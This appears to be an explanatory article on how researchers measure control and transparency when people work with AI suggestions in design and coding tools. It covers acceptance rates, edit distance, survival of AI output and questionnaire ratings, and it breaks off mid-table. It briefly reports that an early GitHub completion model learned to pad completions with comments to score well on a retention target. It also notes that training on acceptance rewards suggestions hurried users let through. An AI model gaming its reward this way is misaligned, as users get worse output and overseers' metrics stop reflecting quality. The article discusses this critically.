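# Measuring Control and Transparency in AI-Assisted Design Tools: Acceptance, Editing, Undo and User Ratings

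## What is measured when a designer works with AI suggestions

Design software now often includes an AI system that suggests changes to the work in progress, such as brightening a face in an image or moving a headline in a layout. The person can apply, alter, dismiss or ignore each suggestion. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tried to check whether being able to refuse suggestions keeps the person in charge, using event logs and questionnaires. Event logs record what the person and the AI did in the tool, and when. In questionnaires, people rate how much control they felt and how well they understood what the AI was doing.

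Measuring how designers handle AI suggestions is also relevant to human oversight, which means a person's real ability to notice, correct or stop an AI system's mistakes. Some laws require such oversight for high-risk systems. A designer who approves or refuses layout changes exercises it on a small scale, in software that can record every click. Much of the measurement method comes from studies of programming and writing assistants, where a suggestion is a stretch of text and what happens to it is fairly easy to track.

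### The course of one suggestion

A designer is laying out a concert poster, and her AI tool proposes setting the date in larger type. The tool can make this proposal because she typed "make the date easier to find", or it can do so automatically, as when a programming assistant offers a line of code because the programmer has stopped typing. Some tools have an option in between. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor called Atelier that accepts typed requests but also has a "Suggest something" command for people with no specific request in mind.

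The tool then shows a preview. The designer can apply the suggestion, which writes the larger date into the poster, or dismiss it, which closes the preview and restores the old date. She can also ignore it and carry on with the photograph. Many tools offer more options. People who build virtual-reality scenes with *EchoLadder* (2025) can apply a suggestion, undo it or ask for a new version. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) presents a sketch-animation tool in which the author of a sketch can accept a proposal, repair it by hand or send it back to the AI with comments.

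After applying a suggestion, the designer may shrink the date a little ten minutes later, undo the suggestion, or undo it just to compare the two versions and then apply it again. The final version goes to the printer.

Most of these steps add an entry to the event log. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and wrote each entry as (*t*, *A*, *P*, *S*), where *t* is the time since the session began, *A* is the event (a suggestion shown, browsed, accepted or rejected), and *P* and *S* are features of the prompt and of the suggestion. Other measures are differences between logged times. For example, in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a logging code-completion tool for students and defined dwell time as the time from when a suggestion appears to when the person starts their next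 action.

Some log entries are already interpretations of what the user did. Copilot logs a rejection whenever the programmer types something that differs from the suggestion, whether the programmer considered and refused it or never read it. A log can also miss suggestions that people use. Hutchison and colleagues found that 34 of their 55 students had, at least once, typed out a suggestion character by character without pressing the accept key. Similarly, if the poster designer got the idea of enlarging the date from the preview but then did it herself, a log of button presses would count the suggestion as ignored.

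### What happens between the entries

A log records individual events, but most of the thinking happens between them. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions and label all 3,137 intervals between log entries. The labels included "Not Thinking", which covers being away from the keyboard, and "Deferring Thought For Later", which means accepting a suggestion before checking it fully. Some programmers accept a suggestion simply because code is easier to read in the editor with its normal colouring. Using the labels, the researchers estimated that programmers spend nearly twice as much time on suggestions as existing metrics indicate. For measuring control, the order of events matters more than the total time, because a suggestion can be logged as "accepted" before the programmer has decided whether it is good.

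Attention, then, is missing from the log. A dwell time of twelve seconds fits careful reading, and it fits a phone call equally well.

Logs also omit the reasons for accepting a suggestion. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, writers accepted suggestions for four main reasons: they agreed with the content, admired the polish of the prose, found it easier to judge a sentence than to write one, or wanted a starting point to modify. All four produce the same log entry. Users of OmniScribble accepted 27 of 32 proposals immediately, and in interviews they explained that some matched what they had pictured while others were close enough not to be worth correcting. In the test environment of *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), automatic recording captured exact times and a complete history of actions, which people recall poorly, but only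 the person could report intent and strategy. Better logging might narrow this gap. *From State Changes to Creative Decisions* (2026) concludes that the problem is largely one of tool design, since software would have to make the decisions behind creative work explicit before a log could record them.

Finally, an ordinary log omits suggestions that the tool could have made but didn't. If the tool could have moved the date to the top of the poster but proposed only to enlarge it, the log has no entry for the move. Engineers could record candidates that the system generated and discarded, but they could not record options that it never generated.

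### Control and authorship

Actual control is what a person can do in the tool and whether doing it has the promised effect. For example, undo should restore the earlier state, and a slider marked "contrast" should change the contrast. Perceived control is how far people say they direct the tool and its result. Either can exist without the other. In the experiments behind *The Illusion of Control*, people browsing a social media feed were more satisfied with it when control settings were present, whether or not the settings worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea again with 762 people, some of whom had a "popularity" slider that only shuffled the posts. Using this dummy slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. The effect is small,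 and people who chose to use the slider may have differed from those who left it alone.

People may also value real control that they never use. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, gave 24 people a spreadsheet assistant that drew up an editable plan before it changed anything. Two edited the plan in the interface, but 14 spoke well of being able to. A log records only the edits people make, so counting edits will underestimate the control those 14 people had. Ratings are also hard to interpret because they partly reflect how well the AI guessed what the user wanted. Participants in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) did not necessarily feel a loss of control when the AI added something they hadn't asked for, provided they found it relevant or useful.

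Actual control has two parts. Control over execution is the power to adjust, reject or reverse what the AI has proposed. The poster designer has plenty of it because she can refuse the larger date, halve the increase or undo it the next day. Control over framing is influence over which options the AI proposes, such as whether it addresses the size of the date or the choice of photograph. She has some of this control when she types a request, but very little when the suggestion is automatic. Kumar and colleagues' assistant also asked clarifying questions before it planned, and participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, so they regularly used their control over framing.

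Framing can matter even when a designer is free to refuse every suggestion. The usual explanation is anchoring, the tendency of later thinking to stay close to whatever came first. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, argue that once people see a polished AI result, their revisions stay close to it and they become editors of the AI's idea. A designer might reject half of the tool's suggestions and still let it determine which problems to fix in a poster and how to fix them. Amin and colleagues, whose participants preferred the AI version of Atelier but felt less in control with it, recommend that studies assess execution, framing and authorship separately.

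Authorship is the willingness to claim public credit for the work. It differs from control and from ownership, which is the feeling that the work is one's own. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) notes that people may claim authorship of AI-generated text that does not feel like theirs. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025), which draws on interviews with 18 writers, divides ownership into ownership of the style, the concept and the effort. Wang and Pushkarna asked eight colleagues to rate the pair's own system on a scale where 3 meant "no change", and the seven who rated each quality gave control an average of 3.89 and authorship 2.75. With so few people and no comparison group, the figures establish little about the system, but they illustrate how much the two ratings can differ within one group. Wang and Pushkarna also hold that felt agency cannot be calculated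 from the division of labour between person and AI. If they are right, researchers cannot work out how much agency a designer felt by counting who moved which element.

### Transparency

Transparency can likewise be actual or perceived. Actual transparency concerns what the tool discloses about the AI's actions and reasons, whether the disclosure is accurate, and whether people can understand it. Perceived transparency is how far people say they can see what the AI does and why. Suppose the poster tool displays the note "date enlarged because it is the smallest text on the page", when a template enlarges every date. The designer may feel well informed even though the explanation is false.

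An accurate explanation can also go unread. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an attention test inside the explanations that accompanied an AI's advice, and participants missed it. The paper concedes that the test was hidden too well, and many of the tasks could be solved at a glance, so the result does not prove that people skip explanations. It does show why a log entry for "explanation displayed" cannot be used as a measure of understanding.

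### Questionnaires and the usual study

Most ratings of control and transparency come from Likert items, which are statements that people rate on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, usually with five or seven points. In *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* (2026), a study of a tool for planning school projects, one typical item on control is "I feel like I am in control of the final outcome, not the AI", and one on transparency is "The working process and logic of the AI tool are understandable to me."

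Researchers turn the answers into numbers and often add several items together. Hsu and colleagues combined "I felt in control" with "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control", reversing the second item's scores so that a high number always meant more control. Answers to the two items correlated at only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking, so the items do not seem to measure quite the same thing.

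A typical study has only about 10 to 30 participants, who each use two versions of a tool, for example one with AI suggestions and one without, and rate both. This within-subjects design lets researchers compare each person's two scores, so someone who habitually gives high marks does not distort the result. But people improve with practice and get tired, so the version they use second may score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the AI. Researchers therefore counterbalance the order, with half the participants starting with one version and half with the other. Trinh and colleagues had only eight participants, who each animated two sketches by hand and two with AI help. Four started by hand and four with the AI, and every sketch appeared equally often in both conditions.

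Counterbalancing controls only for order effects. Kumar and colleagues point out that their tutorial demonstrated the planning version's interface but not the simpler version's, which may have influenced participants' opinions. Almost all participants were also new to such spreadsheet assistants and worked for no more than 20 minutes on each task, so their ratings are first impressions.

### A session with twenty suggestions

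An invented session with the poster tool illustrates the measures. The tool showed 20 suggestions while the designer made her concert poster, and the log contains the following.

| What the designer did | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 4 |
| Dismissed | 2 |
| Applied, then undid for good | 4 |
| Applied and kept | 10 |
| **Total shown** | **20** |

She applied 14 suggestions in all and kept ten, three of which she had undone and then applied again. She later edited six of the ten and left the other four as the tool had proposed them. If she undid and reapplied each of the three only once, the log contains 17 "apply" entries and 7 "undo" entries for the 14 suggestions.

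Readers of this log could see the designer as critical, for keeping half of the tool's 20 suggestions and reworking most of those, or as compliant, for applying 14 of them and perhaps never asking what else the poster needed. The counts don't show whether any of the suggestions was bad. What would the log have to include before anyone could say that the designer had the final say?

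## Acceptance rates

An acceptance rate is the number of suggestions a person applied divided by the number they could have applied. Researchers have to decide which suggestions to include in each number, and the poster designer's session gives five different rates depending on what they decide.

| What counts as accepted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions she applied at least once | All 20 shown | 14/20 = 70% |
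| Suggestions she applied at least once | The 16 she applied or dismissed | 14/16 = 88% |
| Suggestions she applied and did not undo for good | All 20 shown | 10/20 = 50% |
| Suggestions she kept without any edit | All 20 shown | 4/20 = 20% |
| "Apply" entries in the log | All 20 shown | 17/20 = 85% |

The third row is the kept rate and the fourth is the untouched rate. The last row counts button presses instead of suggestions, so its rate would have exceeded 100% if the designer had undone and reapplied suggestions often enough.

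The other four rates all measure something sensible. The second row leaves out the four ignored suggestions, which is fair if she never noticed them. If she read them and chose not to click, they were refusals, and 88% overstates how willing she was to accept suggestions. The untouched rate understates it, because a suggestion that she liked and trimmed slightly counts the same as one she dismissed.

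Published definitions differ just as much. In Clover, Hutchison and colleagues' code-completion tool, a suggestion counts as accepted if the student presses tab and leaves the code alone, or types the suggestion out in full. Pressing tab and then editing at once counts as a rejection. By this rule, the average student accepted 18.4 suggestions, edited 17.7 straight after pressing tab, deleted 0.6 and ignored 36.3, for an acceptance rate of about 25%. If every press of tab counted as an acceptance, the rate for the same sessions would be about 49%. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) proposes a similarly strict numerator for AI-assisted home search, counting only recommendations that people act on without modification.

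The denominator of an acceptance rate can also include cases where no suggestion reaches the screen. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) counted "opportunities" in GitHub Copilot, meaning moments when the software's rules indicated that a suggestion might be appropriate. The average developer accepted a suggestion in 4% of opportunities, but accepted 26% of the suggestions that appeared. Ten minutes later, 12% of the suggestions shown were still in the code unchanged. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the software company JetBrains, 31% of the suggestions the AI generates are ever visible to the programmer, and programmers accept 31% of those. The acceptance rate is therefore 31% of visible suggestions, or about 10% of generated ones.

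Acceptance rates can also be pooled across all suggestions or averaged across users. In the Copilot sessions studied by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers accepted 34.0% of all suggestions, while the mean of the 21 individual rates was 36.5%. The pooled rate gives more weight to people who saw many suggestions. The two figures are close here, but neither shows that individual rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%.

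### EchoLadder's 70 percent

*EchoLadder* reports an acceptance rate for a design tool and the formula used to calculate it. Twelve people with less than a year of professional 3D design experience furnished virtual rooms by speaking to the system, which turned each request into a list of concrete suggestions. They also used a comparison version that had the same AI but changed the room directly instead of listing suggestions. Each person did two tasks in each version, starting from an empty room and placing at least ten objects.

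The study counted a suggestion as accepted if the person applied it and did not retract it, then divided the number accepted by the number the system provided in the task. The mean was 70.2%, with one participant accepting 90% and another 23%. This report calls this measure a kept rate, so the comparable figure for the poster designer is 50%, and the match with its 70% figure is a coincidence.

The strict numerator suits this tool because suggestions arrive as text, and a person has to apply one to see what it does to the room. Eight of the 12 participants worked through suggestions one at a time, while the other four applied them in batches. One of the four said it was faster to apply everything first and clean up afterwards. If the study had counted every applied suggestion as accepted, it would have included ones that these participants applied only to see the result.

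In interviews, participants gave three kinds of reason for turning suggestions down. Some suggestions clashed with what they had in mind. One participant, for example, did not want a dining table. Participants undid other suggestions because they liked the idea well enough but the result had an unsuitable colour or an implausible layout. They also turned suggestions down when they already had enough. One participant stopped after four proposals because the room was sufficiently furnished, and planned to adjust the rest by hand. This last reason does not imply criticism of the remaining suggestions, since the same participant would have had a higher acceptance rate for the same room if the list had been shorter.

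Participants also rated both versions on seven-point scales. EchoLadder scored higher on average for control, preference and quality of execution, but only the difference in inspiration (5.75 against 4) was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said that being able to accept, reject or adjust suggestions gave them a stronger sense of agency. This is reasonable evidence that people liked having the choice, but 12 participants are far too few to establish whether those who accepted more suggestions felt more or less in control.

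The comparison version offered no suggestions to accept, so it had no acceptance rate. The researchers instead compared the share of operations that people carried out by hand, such as moving or recolouring a chair. This share averaged 0.67 with EchoLadder and 0.79 in the comparison version, a significant difference. *EchoLadder* offers two explanations: the suggestions may have saved people trivial manual work, or people may have engaged more in hands-on crafting, presumably in the comparison version. The second explanation would mean that people were less involved when they had suggestions.

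Some of the gap may also come from how the share is calculated. Suppose a person makes 40 manual edits and gives 10 spoken commands, so 80% of the operations are manual. If the same person also clicks on 10 suggestions, and those clicks count as operations, the manual share falls to 67% even though the number of manual edits is the same. The number of manual edits per room would be easier to interpret than the share.

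### Four reasons to accept

Suppose another designer applies 19 of the 20 poster suggestions. The suggestions may all have suited the poster. She may have been in a hurry and clicked without looking. She may have had doubts but trusted the tool over her own judgement, which is deference. Or she may have applied them all so she could judge them in place. Her own judgement decides what goes to the printer only in the first and last cases.

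There is good evidence that the acceptance rate partly reflects the person using the tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted a larger share in the preceding week. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the code before it made no notable difference. The study's model for predicting acceptance was 97.3% accurate with the developer's past acceptance ratio and 90.8% accurate without it. Removing the ratio therefore eliminated most of the model's advantage over always predicting rejection, which would have been right about 90% of the time, since the reported error rates imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten.

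This need not be habit, since a developer who spends weeks on routine code may get good suggestions throughout and accept them on their merits. The study also doesn't show that quality is unimportant. Length and similarity are crude measures of it, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the most important factor, the match between the suggestion and what the developer intends, is unobservable at that moment. The strongest single predictor was the version of the editor, which at this company tends to change with the version of the AI model. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions. The company's explanation is that programming libraries had changed while the model's training data had not.

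Low effort and deference are harder to detect from ordinary logs. In Clover, students with higher tab-acceptance rates also accepted more of the misleading suggestions that the tool deliberately inserted (a correlation of 0.73), though anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept those too. Nkoom proposes comparing the acceptance rate with later outcomes. If home buyers act on most of an AI's recommendations and then rate the homes poorly after touring them, the pattern suggests overreliance, although the listings could also have been misleading enough to fool a careful buyer.

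Mozannar and colleagues have direct data on the fourth reason, accepting now to inspect later, because their programmers labelled their own recordings. When a programmer had checked a suggestion before accepting it, the chance of a later edit was 18%, compared with 53% when the programmer had put off the check. The study was small and used the Copilot of 2022, so the percentages may not carry over to current tools. The postponed suggestions were not significantly longer than the others, although the researchers had first suspected that people put off checking long ones. A better explanation is that Copilot often proposed a program line by line, and one line might call a function that Copilot would only suggest several lines later, so the programmer could not judge the first line until the rest had arrived. A layout tool that proposed a headline, then a photograph, then a colour scheme to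 fit both would put a designer in the same position.

### Timing, defaults and "accept all"

The interface can raise or lower an acceptance rate while the person's opinion of the suggestions stays the same.

Acceptance rates can vary with timing. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. The time itself mattered very little. People who mostly program on weekdays or in office hours accept less in general, and people accept less at times when they do not usually program. A study that tests designers at a time when they don't usually work might therefore record a lower rate than normal for them. The spacing of suggestions may matter as well. Jiang and colleagues found that the average gap between suggestions was longer for the developers who accepted them,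 and suggest that frequent interruptions break concentration.

A time limit can also cause slow acceptances to be counted as rejections. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a completion tool that reports a suggestion as not accepted if the user does anything else or lets ten seconds pass without pressing tab. Clover's students took an average of 12.2 seconds to respond to a suggestion in any way. Under a ten-second rule, some of the suggestions they read carefully and then accepted would have been counted as rejections.

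A tool's default determines whether an ignored suggestion counts as accepted or refused. A programmer who keeps typing refuses a code-completion suggestion, whereas a person who keeps working in a tool that applies changes immediately and offers an undo button accepts the change. If the poster designer's tool had applied suggestions automatically, the four she ignored would have gone into the poster, and her acceptance rate would have risen from 70% to 90% through inattention alone. A preselected "Apply" button that responds to the Enter key could also cause accidental acceptances. Ziegler and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a developer's faulty tab key accepts 80% of suggestions unintentionally.

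An "accept all" button lets a designer decide on a group of suggestions at once. Suppose the poster tool groups its 20 suggestions into four panels of five. The designer finds something useful in each panel and clicks "accept all" four times because it is quicker than choosing suggestions one by one. The log then shows 20 acceptances out of 20, or four out of four if it counts panels. She can still undo the ten suggestions she does not want, which would return her kept rate to 50%, but she first has to find them among the 20 changes to her poster.

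Splitting suggestions has a similar effect, as Ziegler and colleagues noted. Suppose users accept one in four of a tool's suggestions, and its makers then cut each suggestion in half, showing the second half only to users who accepted the first. For every four original suggestions, there are still three refusals but now two acceptances, so the acceptance rate rises from 25% to 40% even though users get no more help.

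### Figures from deployed tools

Makers of design software publish few acceptance rates, and such a rate would need careful definition. For example, *AutoConstrain*, a feature of Autodesk's CAD program Fusion, generates alternative sets of constraints for an engineering sketch. Constraints are rules about the sketch's lines and curves, such as that two lines stay perpendicular or that a circle keeps its radius. If a designer sees four alternatives and picks the one that fits best, the acceptance rate is 25% of the options or 100% of the requests.

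Autodesk researchers Willis, Casey and Zhang (2025) report in *AI Alignment in CAD Design* that their best method fully constrained 93% of sketches, against 9% for the original model, and that professional designers strongly preferred that method. A sketch is fully constrained when every line and curve has a definite position and size, which indicates that it will behave predictably when someone edits it. These percentages do not measure whether designers examined the constraints before choosing them.

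Hestus makes a second Fusion assistant, Sketch Helper. According to the trade publication All3DP, Hestus has released engagement figures which suggest that users frequently accept the assistant's suggestions. All3DP says this level of interaction, if accurate, points to growing trust in the AI. It might, but frequent acceptance could equally come from routine suggestions that need no trust, or from engineers who apply a constraint to see what it does. Even less public data is available for presentation and layout tools.

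Acceptance rate is most developed as a metric in code completion. Much of its standing there comes from a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot, in which Ziegler and colleagues tested whether any measure in the usage logs matched how productive developers felt. They emailed 17,420 users, matched 2,047 survey replies to logs, and averaged each person's agreement with 12 statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Acceptance rate correlated with this average better than any other measure they tried. More demanding measures correlated less well, and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate at all. They reasoned that a suggestion can be valuable as a template to tinker with, even if little of it survives.

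The strongest correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rates accounted for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The study also measured how developers felt about their output, and a developer may feel productive without having checked anything. JetBrains still uses the measure partly because of this result, but de Moor and colleagues cite alongside it an early-2025 trial in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

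Acceptance rates have changed little over four years, even though the underlying models have improved enormously. Copilot users accepted 27% of the suggestions shown in early 2022, and the JetBrains paper of January 2026 reports about 30%. The comparison is loose because the products and their users differ, but one would expect a much larger increase if the rate measured quality alone. Companies also choose how ambitious their suggestions are and set the confidence threshold for showing them, and those choices can hold the rate steady or push it up.

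### Acceptance as a training target

Companies now use acceptance data to build the tools. The code editor Cursor has a completion feature, Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it on users' responses by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. They give a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

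0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward will show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code. Cursor releases updated versions of the model to users throughout the day, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect the data for the next round of training.

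The resulting model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025, makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models had about the same number of chances to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Cursor improved the feature by no longer showing many suggestions that users would have refused.

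GitHub has published comparable figures for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. The last column of this table multiplies the first two changes, treating both as relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

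The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but the largest rise in accepted suggestions. In May and November the rate rose mainly because the tool showed fewer suggestions. This helps anyone who dislikes interruptions, and GitHub made the May change after developers complained of too many suggestions. But the higher rate is not evidence that users had changed, for example by becoming more trusting or more careful. If the poster tool had withheld the six suggestions that the designer ignored or dismissed, she would have made the same poster with an acceptance rate of 100% (14 out of 14).

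JetBrains saw the same pattern in controlled tests of a filter that hides suggestions programmers seem likely to reject. Acceptance rates rose by between 33% and 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, but each group had only 62 to 151 users, so these falls could have been due to chance. Filtering predates Cursor's method. Jackson and colleagues recount that the programmer Parth Thakkar examined Copilot in 2022 and found a scoring model whose inputs included whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

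Once a company trains or filters for acceptance, the rate depends partly on a threshold the company sets. Raising the threshold raises the rate, regardless of who the users are. Training can also change the content of the suggestions, because it rewards whatever people accept, for whichever of the four reasons they accept it. A small, plausible change that hurried users let through is rewarded as much as one they examined and admired. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on the rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

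This could reduce a designer's control over framing. A poster tool with the same training might learn that people rarely refuse a slightly larger date but often refuse a new photograph, and so suggest only changes to type size. The designer would then refuse very little and appear satisfied, but would no longer see the suggestions they might have disagreed with. No study cited here has tested whether this happens in design software, but the training incentive favours it.

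GitHub addressed this problem by targeting several measures at once, including the number of characters that people accept and then keep. With its newer completion model, accepted-and-retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Retention is a stricter test than acceptance because people have time to notice and remove suggestions they accepted carelessly. Targeting retention can also cause problems. An early version of the model learned to write overlong completions padded with comments, which GitHub had to penalise.

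Keeping acceptance out of training does not fully solve the problem. GitHub trains its next edit suggestions using another AI model's grades for correctness and readability. But it then tests the most promising candidates on a small share of real requests and uses acceptance, hiding and speed to decide which to release. Over one summer, nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May model. Choosing among so many candidates partly by acceptance rate also favours models that are good at getting accepted.

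CAD offers a cleaner alternative because software can check some of the work. Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, trained their model on feedback from Fusion's constraint solver, which works out where every line must go, rather than on users' clicks. The training rewarded lines and points that the model's constraints fully determined, and penalized sketches that became distorted or had no solution. An acceptance rate for such a tool would still depend on defaults and on the number of options, but it would come from people whose approval the model had not been trained to win. Most layout decisions have no equivalent of a solver, so only some design tools can use this approach.

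When a tool does filter for acceptance, researchers can still get more informative data by switching the filter off. De Moor and colleagues explain that JetBrains has to do this to train a new filter, since otherwise the data would contain only suggestions that had passed the old one. Switching the filter off makes the experience noticeably worse for users. A study of designers could limit this effect by leaving a small random share of suggestions unfiltered and calculating the acceptance rate from those alone.

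## Editing after acceptance

The poster designer kept ten of the tool's suggestions and edited six of them. Her modification rate, the share of kept suggestions she later changed, is 60%. A date she shrank by a millimetre counts the same as one she redrew from scratch.

The amount of editing measured after acceptance also depends on what counts as an edit. Layout software moves elements on its own, so if a designer widens a photograph on a page, the tool may push the date further down. The log then records a new position for the date, even though she never touched it. To measure what she edited, a researcher has to count only the changes she made to each element herself.

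Edit distance measures how far the final version of an element is from the AI's proposal. Survival measures whether an accepted suggestion remains, or how much of it does, after a set time or in the finished work, and it can be defined strictly or leniently. Of the 14 suggestions the designer applied, ten (71%) were in the finished poster in some form, but only four (29%) were there exactly as the tool proposed them.

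### How large is an edit?

For text, a common choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (every character has to change):

*d* = *L*(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Suppose the tool proposes the line "Doors open at 7 pm", which has 18 characters including spaces. If the designer changes the 7 to an 8, the distance is 1/18, or 0.06. If she cuts the line to "Doors 7 pm", she deletes eight characters and the distance is 8/18, or 0.44. Only the first edit changes information the audience needs, even though its distance is smaller.

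A layout element has no characters to count, but a researcher can combine changes in its position, size and colour into a weighted distance:

*D* = *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*s* + *w*₃*c*

Here *p* is the distance the element moved divided by the diagonal of the page, *s* is the change in its height divided by the larger of the two heights, and *c* is the difference between the old and new colours as a share of the difference between black and white. The weights add up to 1. The poster measures 600 by 800 mm, so its diagonal is 1,000 mm. With equal weights, two possible edits to the date work out as follows.

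| Edit to the date | *p* | *s* | *c* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 10 mm inwards from the edge | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Moved 400 mm to the opposite corner, shrunk from 50 to 40 mm, changed from white to pale yellow | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The second edit is 75 times as large as the first, but it could matter less. If the tool had placed the date so close to the edge that the printer's trimming would have cut off its last digit, the 10 mm shift keeps the date complete. If both corners were equally empty and the smaller, yellower date is still the largest text on the page, a passer-by would read either version just as easily, and the large edit is a matter of taste.

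Better weights would not solve this, because the first edit is smaller on every component. The formula compares an element only with its own earlier version, but much of a layout's quality depends on how elements relate to their neighbours and to the page. In addition to measuring the distance, a researcher could check the layout before and after the edit, for example to see whether the date overlaps other text, contrasts with its background and lies inside the trim line.

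### How much of the AI's work survives

To measure survival, researchers need a record of where each piece of the finished work came from. An influential example for writing is *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022), a dataset of 1,445 sessions in which 63 writers worked with the language model GPT-3. The editor stored every insertion, deletion, cursor movement and suggestion with a time and a snapshot of the text, so anyone can replay the writing of each story or essay. Other researchers have reused the logs, for example in *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), which counts 17 pieces of information for each event.

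The writers accepted suggestions 72.3% of the time, yet they wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. The first figure is a percentage of decisions and the second is a percentage of words. Writers asked for suggestions about 12 times per session, and the finished texts averaged 418 words, so they could accept most suggestions and still write most of the text themselves.

Counting surviving words can also understate the AI's influence. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers later reused a fifth of those names. One writer accepted a sentence mentioning a "Dr. John" and then built a plot around the doctor's holiday. Under a survival measure, only that sentence counts as GPT-3's, and everything that followed from it counts as the writer's. Lee and colleagues add that writers may take ideas even from suggestions they dismiss.

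In programming, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. The sessions came from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. The researchers measured survival in the 48% of sessions that they could match unambiguously to the code the developer saved. To trace authorship, they replayed every change the agent had made to a file, labelled each line as the agent's or as already present, and then checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit, the version that the developer saved to the project's history. They calculated two rates:

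coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after the agent's own rewriting

Coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. The survival rate is higher because it excludes lines that the agent replaced before the developer committed anything.

Developers deleted or left out about 30% of what the agents wrote and overwrote less than 3% by hand, while the agents overwrote about 8%. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, developers objected to or corrected the agent's work in about 46% of their prompts, according to labels assigned by a language model. Much of the editing was now done through prompts instead of by hand. If the poster designer types "make the date a bit smaller", she has edited the suggestion just as if she had resized it herself, but her edit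 will be recorded as the AI's if the log attributes each change to whoever carried it out.

The rates are also uncertain in both directions. Survival looks higher than it was because the dataset omits sessions in which a developer abandoned the agent's work altogether. It could also look too low, because a developer might delete a line and use the same idea elsewhere. This second problem seems small, since Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 had not reappeared in any form.

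A high survival rate is hard to interpret. Developers committed 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% where person and agent both contributed. The agent may have done better work in the first group, or developers may have checked it less. Commits from the first group also introduced about three times as many potential security flaws per line (0.47 per 1,000 lines, against 0.15). Lax checking is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, although the two groups may also have been building different kinds of software. The rise in the overall survival rate, from 44.3% in the first release of the data in April 2026 to 59.4% by September, is also hard to interpret, because the number of projects more than tripled and the mix of agents changed over that period.

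### Curating, creating and undoing

Some researchers have classified edits by type as well as measuring their size. Wu, Terry and Cai (2022), in *AI Chains*, tested a tool that splits a task into visible steps. One task was to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into friendly advice. The first step listed the problems, the second proposed remedies for each, and the third combined everything into a paragraph. People could edit the result of each step before the next step used it. Twenty people each did one task twice, once in steps and once in a single text box. Both versions used Google's early language model LaMDA.

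Software compared the text before and after each run of the model to classify the person's edits between runs. Removing the model's output, so that the text became more like its earlier state, counted as undoing. Adding new content without changing anything else counted as creating. Any other change to the existing text counted as curating. Running the model again with no changes, or only formatting changes, did not count as an edit.

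| | Single text box | Visible steps |
|---|---|---|
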